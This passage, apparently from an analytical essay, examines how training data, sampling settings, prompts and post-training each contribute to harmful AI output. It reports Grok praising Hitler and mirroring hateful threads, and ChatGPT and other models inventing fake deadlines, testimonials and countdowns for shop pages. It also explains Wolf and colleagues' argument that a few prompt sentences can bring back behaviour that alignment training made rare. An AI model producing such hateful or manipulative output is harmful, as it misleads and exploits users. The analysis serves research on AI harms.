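Sharpening favours whatever is already most common, which may be the harmless option. Suppose a single choice decides whether a lamp shop's page gets a false countdown, and the model gives the countdown a probability of 10%. At temperature 0.5, that probability falls to $0.01/(0.01 + 0.81)$, about 1.2%. If the starting probability were 60%, the same temperature would make the countdown more common. Real pages involve thousands of token choices, and temperature acts on each separately, so the effect on a whole page is harder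 to predict.

Image generators have a similar setting, the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Roughly, the generator compares what it would draw for the prompt with what it would draw for an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the picture and $w$ for the guidance scale, it aims for

$$p_w(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{w}\, p(y)^{1-w}$$

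where $p(y)$ is the distribution for the empty prompt. At $w = 1$ this is just $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution that training fits to the data. Defaults are usually much higher, because stronger guidance gives pictures that fit the prompt better. Seshadri and colleagues used the default of 7.5 throughout, so some of the amplification they couldn't explain may come from guidance.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They define model bias as the gap between a target, such as the training data, and the model's output at a reference guidance scale. Guidance bias is the further change when the scale moves away from that reference. In FLUX.2, a recent generator, the share of women in pictures of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points as the scale went from 1 to 5 with the same prompts.

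In FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority for 96.2% of prompt-occupation combinations when the occupation was male-majority, but for only 39.6% when it was female-majority. Kim and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the model's tendency to draw women when the prompt is empty. In a simplified calculation, if the empty prompt gives 60% women and $w$ is 2, an occupation with 40% women gets weights of $0.4^2/0.6 = 0.27$ for women and $0.6^2/0.4 = 0.90$ for men, so the share of women falls to 23%. For an occupation with 60% women, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, and the share stays at 60%. When the team tested the explanation by shifting the empty prompt towards men, the asymmetry shrank.

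*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that the sampling method and its parameters can also change the bias of an image generator without retraining. The quantity $h(D, T, x)$, the probability of a harm given corpus, post-training and prompt, should therefore include the sampling settings as a fourth input. A comparison between two corpora or two prompts is fair only if these settings stay the same. Adjusting them is also an easy fix, since a developer can change a guidance scale in seconds.

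### Vulnerable code

Gender in pictures is unusually easy to compare between training data and output, because researchers can measure it the same way in both. With text and code, they often have to compare measures that aren't equivalent.

The best-known example is GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce (2021) gave it 89 programming tasks in which security mistakes are likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. The study didn't give the same tasks to human programmers or measure how much of the code in Copilot's training data was vulnerable, so it can't show whether Copilot's rate was higher than either.

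In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) compared Copilot with human programmers at 153 places in real software where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that someone later repaired. They deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue. It wrote the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%), the eventual repair in 39 (25.5%) and something else in 63 (41.2%). They conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers.

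The numbers don't support that conclusion, because the sample includes only cases where a human had made a mistake. The human failure rate is 100% by construction, so even a second programmer of the same skill would look better by avoiding some of the 153 mistakes. A fair comparison would give the same unfinished files to other programmers, or include places where the original programmer got it right. Asare and colleagues also didn't check whether Copilot had introduced new vulnerabilities, so the 63 other completions may or may not be safe.

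Asare and colleagues' results hint that the training data had an influence. Copilot wrote the repair 15.7% of the time for vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 40.6% of the time for those published in 2019, while the rate at which it repeated the vulnerability hardly changed. Perhaps newer code in the corpus more often contained the safer pattern, but GitHub hasn't published the corpus, and Asare and colleagues could not rule out that it included some of the files. Both studies used an early Copilot that is far weaker than current coding models, but their percentages still circulate, and *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) repeats both.

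### Political content

Political opinions can be compared with training data more directly, because some corpora are open. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three language models with published corpora: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used other language models to classify a random sample of documents from each corpus as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral. In the pretraining data, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

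They compared this with the models' behaviour by measuring stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The score for the data is the number of documents in favour minus the number against, divided by their sum. The score for a model comes from its answers to 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions with 30 sampled answers per version. The average correlation between a model's scores and those of its data was 0.88.

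This association is strong, but it leaves open whether the model amplifies the stances in its data and which data matter. A correlation doesn't change if every stance in the model is twice as extreme as in the data, so 0.88 is compatible with amplification, exact matching or dilution. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably resemble a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as closely as its own. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, so small differences between correlations mean little. Ceron and colleagues say that the result is not causal.

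They also found a possible route to amplification through post-training. OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples contain less political content than its pretraining data, but that content is more one-sided, with 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. On five of the eight issues, the stance in these examples was significantly stronger than in the pretraining corpora. An assistant that adopted those stronger stances would match its fine-tuning data but appear to amplify its pretraining corpus. However, the base model's opinions already leaned in the same direction, so post-training didn't create the lean.

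### State media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data. They first searched CulturaX, an open corpus from web crawls, for documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. These made up 1.64% of the 189 million Chinese-language documents, but between 3.28% and 23.98% of those that mention particular political leaders or institutions. The higher rates are much more relevant to questions about Chinese politics than the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

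Researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a model whose parameters are public, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the state, other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Chinese text in general therefore has some effect, and scripted news adds to it.

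This is causal evidence that such documents can change a model. It doesn't measure their effect in commercial systems, where scripted news is a small part of the training data, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training. It also doesn't show amplification, because "more favourable 80% of the time" and "1.64% of documents" are in different units. The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, and the difference could be a single adjective.

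In commercial models, the researchers could vary only the prompt. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine assistants, who saw the answers in one language and without labels, judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The Chinese prompts contained no request for a favourable answer. One explanation is that the language moves the model towards a different part of its training corpus, with a different conditional base rate. A similar pattern appeared in 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its language were compared with those in English. State media can be a large part of the training data in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by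 136 Countries* (2026) puts its share of web data at 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven base models with their post-trained versions and argues for a rival explanation, that companies introduce the slant in post-training. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese made all seven base models more favourable to China, mostly by small amounts. It made five of the post-trained models more favourable and two less favourable, and their average shift was not significantly larger than that of the base models. Because the base models had not yet had any post-training, their shift fits an influence from the corpus, even if later training has a larger effect on a model's overall position.

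Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing in line with the Chinese state in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. The increase from English to Chinese was about the same across model families, wherever their developers were based. This suggests that the slant does not come only from Chinese companies' post-training, since models from elsewhere should then have shown a smaller increase.

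## What a prompt adds

Elicitation means raising the probability of a behaviour by changing the prompt while the model stays fixed, as researchers did when they put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. The amount that prompt $x_1$ elicits is the gap between the two rates in the definition of instruction-induced harm:

$$E(x_1) = h(D,T,x_1) - h(D,T,x_0)$$

The neutral prompt $x_0$ is often the harder of the two to choose. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared two ways of writing prompts on political topics, either filling in a template or having a language model write the whole prompt. In 18 settings meant to be neutral, Grok 4.3's responses to the templated prompts were 0.36 from neutral on average, compared with 0.05 for the model-written ones. For GPT-5.4 mini, the distances were 0.48 and 0.07. The measured effect of the same slanted prompt could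 therefore be large or small, depending on which neutral prompt is the baseline. Testing several neutral wordings shows how much the result varies with that choice.

### Four grades of prompt

Prompts also differ in how much of the harm they already contain. For the lamp shop's false countdown, the grades might look like this:

| Grade | Example | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare task | "Write a product page for this lamp." | The hard sell, the pressure and the false deadline |
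| Goal | "Write a page that sells as many lamps as possible." | The pressure and the false deadline |
| Persona or tone | "Write it like a pushy market trader." | The false deadline |
| Open request | "Add a countdown that restarts on every visit." | Only the code |

This ranks prompts by their content, but ranking them by their effects might give a different order. For example, a prompt that sets a sales goal could raise the rate of false countdowns more than one that asks for a pushy tone.

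The boundaries between tasks, goals and personas are blurry. "Write a landing page" includes a goal as well as a task, because marketers use the term for a page built to turn visitors into customers. "Write it as our best salesman would" names a persona, but the only information it gives about the salesman is that he sells a lot, so it also sets a goal.

A prompt can also set a tone without naming a task. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) tested three Qwen3 base models with the opening "I'm sick of all the politically correct". The opening makes no request and insults nobody, but it sounds like the start of a rant, and all three models continued it as one. Two of the continuations scored above 0.95 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

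When a prompt is a leading question, it is hard to tell whether it openly requests harmful content or only sets a tone. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem", meaning Jewish people. Grok named Hitler. The user had not openly asked for praise of Hitler, but the question assumed that Jews were a problem and invited an answer like the one Grok gave. Two exchanges in *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on the social network X, are easier to classify. One user openly requested profanity, along with a persona, by asking for a translation with curse words in the style of Snoop Dogg. Another only set a tone, by swearing at Grok while asking about boiling water, and got a correct explanation full of swearing.

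When a prompt openly requests harmful content, it is fair to say that the prompt caused the harm. The prompt specifies the harm, so a model with no harmful habits could produce it just by following instructions, though the developer may still be at fault for not training the model to refuse. When a prompt sets only a goal or a tone, the model supplies the harmful part itself, and it is more accurate to say that the prompt raised the rate of harmful output by a certain number of points. The question about historical figures belongs in this second group because Grok could have rejected its premise.

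Trying the same prompt on several models can help separate the prompt's effect from that of the training data. If one model produces false countdowns when given a sales goal and another doesn't, the prompt alone can't explain the difference. If they all do, the goal may be responsible, or the models may have learned the pattern from the same web pages.

### The prompt as evidence about who is writing

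A base model can continue a rant because its corpus contained rants. On one view every prompted harm works this way: the corpus contains many kinds of writer, and the prompt only affects which kind the model imitates. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture

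$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved source, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. The sources could be groups of websites, such as shops that lie to customers and shops that don't. A prompt $s$ is then evidence about which source is writing, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

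Suppose dishonest shops have a weight of 1 in 1,000, so the odds start at 1 to 999. The lamp shop's owner writes a prompt with three clauses of sales talk, each ten times as likely to come from a dishonest shop as from an honest one. The odds rise to 10 to 999 (about 1%) after one clause, 100 to 999 (about 9%) after two, and 1,000 to 999 (about 50%) after three. If dishonest shops put a false countdown on 80% of their pages and honest shops never do, the chance that the generated page has one rises from 0.08% to 40%, even though none of the clauses mentions a timer.

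Rarity gives surprisingly little protection. A source with a weight of one in a million needs only three more such clauses to reach even odds. Wolf and colleagues prove a general version, in which every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the ill-behaved source's expected score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number, then some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and it needs no more sentences than

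$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence, measured as the log-likelihood ratio. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a likelihood ratio of 10 per sentence, the formula gives 4.6, so five sentences are enough. If the premises hold, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves some fairly short prompt that brings it back.

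Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant model from Meta. They couldn't extract an ill-behaved source from it, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. Their fitted values predicted that the original model would shift after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. The estimate of $\beta$ was a fifth as large in a base model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

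### Where the mixture argument can fail

Multiplying by ten for each clause assumes that each one adds new evidence. "Last chance" and "final hours" mean nearly the same thing, so the second adds little once the first is there. The theorem also requires the ill-behaved source to stay bad after every possible prompt, but a dishonest shop may still describe a lamp's dimensions honestly.

Another premise is that the prompt and the output come from the same writer. That suits a base model continuing a web page. In a chat, however, the user writes the prompt and the assistant replies, so a hostile message is mainly evidence about the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran a related test, adding a question about gun control to conversations in which users had revealed their views on abortion. Only Grok's answers on guns matched the political side the user had taken on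 abortion. The other systems evidently didn't adopt the user's politics, at least on a new subject.

A more basic objection is that a model can combine harmless knowledge into a harm that no document contains. It can learn from a programming tutorial how to restart a timer when a page loads, and from a marketing textbook that deadlines make people buy. If a user asks it to increase sales, the model might combine the two into a false countdown, even if its developers had removed every page that had one. The training data would then contain no example of the harm for the prompt to select.

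The mixture argument's equation still holds, because any distribution can be split into a worse-behaved part and a better-behaved part. Justified this way, however, $P_-$ is a label for whatever harmful text the model can produce, and the equation no longer implies that the harm came from harmful documents or that filtering them would prevent it.

Post-training also changes the mixture, as fine-tuning on insecure code does in emergent misalignment, so the share of ill-behaved writers in the corpus isn't the $\alpha$ of the finished assistant. Where the mixture argument holds, a prompt's effect depends on training, which makes it harder to divide a harm between the prompt and the training data.

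### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the classic measurements of what prompts add. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, they cut about 100,000 web sentences in half and had five language models continue the first halves. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates whether a text is rude or disrespectful, and counted scores of 0.5 or above as toxic.

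They also continued the pretraining of one model, GPT-2, on about 150,000 further documents, either non-toxic or toxic. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2, further trained on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2, further trained on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

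Both the prompt and the training data had a large effect on the rate of toxic output. Non-toxic prompts lowered it even in the model trained on toxic text. This is expected under the mixture argument, since an inoffensive opening is evidence that the text comes from a better-behaved writer.

Each of these percentages is the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts. For GPT-2 without a prompt, 33% corresponds to about 1.6% per attempt, since $1-(1-0.016)^{25} \approx 0.33$. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), GPT-2 generated one continuation per prompt, and about 4.2% of its continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic.

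The non-toxic prompts weren't neutral either. Gehman and colleagues chose half of their sentences from those that scored as toxic, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were toxic on their own. More than a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must therefore be inoffensive openings of toxic sentences. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would often continue these with toxic text, so the 48% overstates how often GPT-2 produced toxic text after ordinary text. Among the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text, the innocuous ones tended to end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

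By their own description, Gehman and colleagues ran CTRL, a model trained on several kinds of text, with a marker that selects Wikipedia style. They nevertheless called it "trained on just Wikipedia" and were surprised that it was almost as toxic as the other models when prompted. The marker made unprompted text much less toxic. After toxic prompts, the toxicity rate was 82% with the Wikipedia marker and 85% with the marker for web text, so the toxic words that followed the marker in the prompt nearly cancelled its effect.

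Toxicity scores have their own errors. Perspective API's ratings matched the researchers' judgments on 80 of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Such tools also tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

### What newer studies find

Post-training has since reduced toxicity at every grade of prompt, but toxic prompts still have a large effect on small open models. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, post-training cut the toxicity rate from 20.3% to 2.6% on non-toxic prompts and from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic ones. The difference between the two rates fell from 78 points to 60, while their ratio rose from 5 to 24, so post-training made the model less sensitive to the prompt by the first measure and more sensitive by the second. The paper describes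 the toxicity rate both as a frequency and as an average score, so it is only safe to compare these figures within the study.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs. Four post-trained Llama and Qwen models gave toxic responses to between 34% and 40% of the prompts.

Later training can also undo some of the improvement. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, took 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 collection and added a system prompt that was either neutral or prohibited toxic content. They compared ordinary assistants with versions trained to reason step by step:

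| Model | Toxicity, neutral system prompt | Toxicity, prohibiting system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistants | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning | 31.4% | 20.9% |

Fine-tuning on reasoning more than doubled toxicity and left the prohibition with almost no effect. Reinforcement learning also raised toxicity, but the prohibition then removed 10 points instead of 4. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, so the results may not hold for those. Still, a business that relies on a protective system prompt has reason to retest it whenever its supplier updates the model.

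### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed.

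xAI blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

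Ablation is a good method here because it changes the prompt while holding the model fixed. The prompt lines set a persona and a tone, and none of them mentions Jews or Hitler, so the hateful content had to come from the users' posts or from the model. An instruction to match the tone of a thread also removes the usual separation between user and assistant, so a hostile post becomes evidence of how Grok should sound. This fits Musk's description, quoted by PC Gamer, of Grok as "too compliant to user prompts".

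Other evidence is mixed. The blogger thezvi relays reports in *No, Grok, No* that the private version of Grok behaved normally during the incident, as one would expect if the public bot's instructions were at fault. But Engadget writes that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting, which mirroring explains less well. Screenshots can't show whether those references were prompted, because messages to Grok can contain invisible text.

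xAI went further and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. Ablations on one model can't show that. They show that the lines made a difference to Grok, but another model might have followed the same lines and been merely blunt. The natural test would be to give several models the same instructions and the same threads, and xAI's account mentions no such comparison. It also gives no rates, so it doesn't show whether one line would have been enough or how often Grok produced such posts without any of them.

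Before xAI published its account, people suspected a different line. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The blogger thezvi was confident that adding this line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. Both views were informed guesses, and neither concerned the three lines that xAI later blamed, but they raise the question of why a few sentences about tone could override Grok's post-training.

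xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, so hateful posts could have influenced it through its training data as well as through the thread it was answering. The Decoder notes that xAI has published its system prompts but very little about its training data or alignment methods.

Text from the web can also enter a prompt without the user's knowledge. xAI later said that its next model, Grok 4, had searched the internet when someone asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). The question was about as simple as a prompt can be, and the harmful content came from a search result, so filtering the training data would not have prevented this.

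Outsiders probably can't repeat xAI's ablations. The dates suggest that the public bot was running on Grok 3, which is no longer available to query, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*.

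## Deceptive design in generated web shops

Researchers have counted deceptive design in real web shops, in pages that models wrote without a sales goal, and in pages that models wrote with one. Few harms have been counted in all three settings, so deceptive design is a good case for testing the common explanation that models learn harms from their training data. Commenting on one of these studies, the philosopher Carissa Véliz told Fast Company that if ChatGPT builds unethical websites, "it's because it's been trained with data of unethical websites". She may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest.

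### Twenty pages for a shoe shop

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, studied 20 people who used ChatGPT to build pages for an imaginary shoe company. Ten made a catalogue that included the company's own sneaker, "The Schu", alongside other brands. The other ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes to make customers more likely to choose The Schu or to sign up.

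Krauß and colleagues wanted ChatGPT to choose the methods, so they kept only sessions with neutral prompts. They counted a prompt as neutral only if it named no design object (such as a button) or operation (such as enlarging or highlighting) and contained no words such as "force" or "prevent". They excluded one session because the participant had asked ChatGPT to "force users sign up to the newsletter".

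This rule allows prompts to state goals. In one accepted prompt, the user complained about weak sales and asked ChatGPT to make customers even more likely to buy The Schu than the other shoes. The prompt is neutral about methods, but it gives the model a reason to manipulate customers. Only the requests for the first page come close to naming only a task.

Deceptive patterns appeared on 6 of the 20 first pages and on all 20 final pages, which averaged five each. All eight patterns on the first pages were interface interference, the use of layout or emphasis to favour some choices over others. Of the 101 on the final pages, 57 were social engineering, which exploits urgency, scarcity or other people's opinions. These included 18 discounts, 11 limited-time messages, 11 testimonials or endorsements and 2 countdown timers. ChatGPT had invented all the details, since the shop didn't exist.

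The sales and sign-up goals probably caused much of this increase, but the study can't show how much, because no control group revised its pages without such a goal. Two rounds of revision tend to make a page longer and busier, which leaves more room for deceptive patterns. A participant who had instead asked ChatGPT twice to "improve the page" might also have received testimonials and a discount. ChatGPT presented many of its additions as ways to meet the goal, and one reply mentioned "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof", but a model's explanation of its output is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

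Some of the patterns are also close to what participants requested. It is hard to make customers prefer one shoe to the others without steering them, and the obvious ways to steer them are to list that shoe first and make it more prominent. Those two patterns account for 23 of the 101 and are much easier to defend than an invented customer review. Krauß and colleagues added first-place positioning to the existing classification and concede that their additions are arguable.

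The first pages are the study's best evidence about default output, but there are only 20. Six out of 20 is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. None of the first pages had social engineering, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. Mathur and colleagues' crawl found dark patterns of any kind on 11.1% of real shops, so the first pages can't show that ChatGPT's defaults are less deceptive than real shops.

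Krauß and colleagues also gave five participants' prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's final pages contained 22 deceptive patterns in total and Gemini's contained 5, compared with 30 in ChatGPT's. The prompts were the same, so the choice of model seems to matter. But three of the five sets of prompts came from sessions with unusually high ChatGPT counts, so ChatGPT might also have produced fewer on a second run. Gemini also sometimes proposed changes without putting them into the code.

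### A thousand shop components

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test with a fixed set of prompts. They had DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 15 parts of a shopping site, such as a deal banner, a shopping cart and an order tracker. Each model wrote each part six times under each of three system prompts, which stressed business interests, users' interests or neither. This produced 15 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 1,080 components.

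| Interests in the system prompt | Components with a deceptive design | Rate | Total deceptive designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 168 of 360 | 46.7% | 263 |
| None (baseline) | 189 of 360 | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business | 246 of 360 | 68.3% | 504 |

Business goals raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 23. The number of deceptive designs rose even more, by 71%, because many components now contained several. Stressing users' interests lowered the rate by 5.8 points, but this change was not statistically significant.

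The type of component made much more difference than the prompt. The rate ranged from 5.6% for search panels to 100% for deal banners. The 52.5% baseline therefore depends heavily on which components Chen and colleagues included, and more banners would have raised it. Adding a business goal could not raise the rate for banners, since all of them were deceptive without one. A deal banner exists to promote a sale, so naming the component already implies a goal.

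The rate ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that the two models with the highest rates, Gemini and Grok, are built for reasoning, and suggest that reasoning may help a model deceive. Four models are too few to test this, because they also differ in training data and post-training.

An earlier version of the study, *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025), found a much smaller effect of business goals. Using older models, it reported deceptive designs in 36.5% of components at baseline and 40.4% with company interests in the prompt. With only 104 components per condition, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 17 points, which includes both no effect and the 15.8-point effect in the larger study.

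### Prompts that discourage deception

In a follow-up with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and six of the components, Chen and colleagues tested three prompts intended to reduce deception:

| System prompt | Components with a deceptive design | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39 of 72 | 54.2% |
| Original prompt about users' interests | 41 of 72 | 56.9% |
| "Avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns" | 35 of 72 | 48.6% |
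| Six rules defining deception | 33 of 72 | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values | 28 of 72 | 38.9% |

The values prompt included rules about informed consent, privacy and helping users feel calm and in control. With it, models used more neutral colours and, on one product card, a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now". The original prompt may have failed because advice on usability and persuasion overlaps. For example, that prompt called for high visibility, and some models responded with sales banners in vibrant gradients.

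The differences across the five conditions were not significant (p = 0.21). This is only weak evidence that the prompts don't work, because the sample was small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54.2% to 38.9%, a study would need about 160 components per condition, more than twice as many as this one had.

The models also responded differently to the values prompt, which the average doesn't show. Gemini's count fell from 22 of 36 components to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. If that difference is real, a business can't assume a protective prompt that works on one model will work on another.

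### An instruction to imitate real shops

Chen and colleagues describe deceptive design as a "harmful default" that emerges without explicit prompting. However, even in the baseline condition, they instructed the models in the system prompt to make each component closely resemble one on a real-world shopping website. If real shops often use deceptive designs, this instruction already amounted to a request for something similar.

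Other instructions may also have had an effect. The earlier version's prompt told models to write real text instead of placeholders, so a model asked for a deal banner had to make up a deal. The later study required models to explain their design choices and the triggers behind them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why they found so many cases of forced registration and of colour used to influence customers.

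Someone who asks for "a newsletter sign-up form in HTML" gives none of these instructions. The default rate for that person could be well below 52.5%, or it could be about the same if models imitate real shops anyway. The study has no condition without the instruction, so we can't tell which is true from its results. The shoe study had no such standard instruction, and only 30% of its first pages had a deceptive pattern, even though a whole page has more room for one than a single component does. But it used a different model, looser prompts, and a different coding procedure.

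The instruction to imitate may also have raised the baseline, leaving less room for the business goal to raise the rate further. In that case, the 15.8-point estimate for business goals could understate how much a sales target adds to a plain request.

It is also unclear whether the resulting harm counts as inherited. If the designs disappeared without the instruction, they would count as instruction-induced, but a different training corpus might also have prevented them, because a model can only imitate what it has learned about real shops.

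### Do models copy real shops?

If models simply copied the shops in their training data, they should use roughly the same mix of deceptive designs. Chen and colleagues compared their results with the crawl by Mathur and colleagues and found an almost opposite mix. The table adds the final pages from the shoe study:

| Strategy | Real shops (Mathur and colleagues) | Generated components (Chen and colleagues) | Final shoe-shop pages (Krauß and colleagues) |
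|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 91.0% | 14.0% | 56% |
| Interface interference | 5.6% | 63.2% | 30% |
| All others | 3.5% | 22.8% | 14% |

Each figure is a share of the deceptive designs found, so the table doesn't show how common deception was overall. Chen and colleagues infer that models are more likely than human designers to use interface interference, and that humans use it more selectively.

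The crawl can't support that conclusion, because its text-based method mostly missed patterns that depend on style and colour. It found 1,654 cases of social engineering and 101 of interface interference, whereas the generated components had about 4.5 cases of interface interference for every case of social engineering. To match that ratio, the 11,286 real shops would need about 7,500 cases of interface interference, or two for every three shops. That is plausible if a brightly coloured "Buy now" button beside a faint alternative counts as a case.

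Whether a bright button counts as deceptive may depend on the designer's stated reason for it. Chen and colleagues' annotators considered both the components and the models' stated reasons for them. A model's stated reason might be that a bright button promoted a "beneficial action", when the action mainly benefited the business. Mathur and colleagues had no such statements from the owners of real shops.

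Interface interference was far from dominant in the earlier version of Chen and colleagues' study. Its annotators, who worked from screenshots and used a different classification, recorded 19 limited-time messages without a deadline and 10 countdown timers, but only 11 cases of brighter or green buttons favouring the company. The change between versions suggests how much the coding method matters, though the models and components also differed, so the method may not explain all of it.

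The studies also group patterns differently. Confirmshaming means wording a refusal to make the customer feel bad, as in "No thanks, I hate saving money". Mathur and colleagues classed its 169 cases as misdirection, along with visual tricks. In the comparison, confirmshaming counts as social engineering. Moving it to interface interference would change the crawl's shares to 81.7% social engineering and 14.9% interface interference, which narrows the gap only slightly.

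Isolated components have a larger effect on the mix of dark patterns. More than a third of the dark patterns in the crawl were low-stock messages, which have no natural place in an order tracker or a login form. Chen and colleagues found no customer endorsements, which are common on whole pages, and give the same reason. The shoe-shop pages were complete, and their mix was much closer to that of real shops.

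In Chen and colleagues' study, business goals added 210 deceptive designs, of which 175 were interface interference and only 31 were social engineering. So a goal doesn't always shift the mix towards urgency and scarcity, and the shoe study's sales goal is a less likely explanation for its closer mix. Having a whole page to fill or being asked repeatedly for better results may matter more.

Even a model that copied its training corpus perfectly might not match the live web. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supply shops with ready-made dark patterns. When a shop loads these through a script, the messages may appear in a customer's browser, and so in the study's crawl, but not in the saved page that ends up in a corpus.

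The opposite mixes are therefore not evidence for or against copying, because any explanation of the generated components has to allow for the same differences in measurement. Models may copy general conventions of web design more than the habits of working shops. Shin, Gao and colleagues, in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), note that generative AI often reproduces the dominant styles in its training data. Templates and tutorials usually highlight one button or one price plan, but a claim that only three lamps are left would serve little purpose in them. A model that learned mostly from them would produce a lot of interface interference and little false scarcity. This is a guess, and testing it would require knowing what the models trained on.

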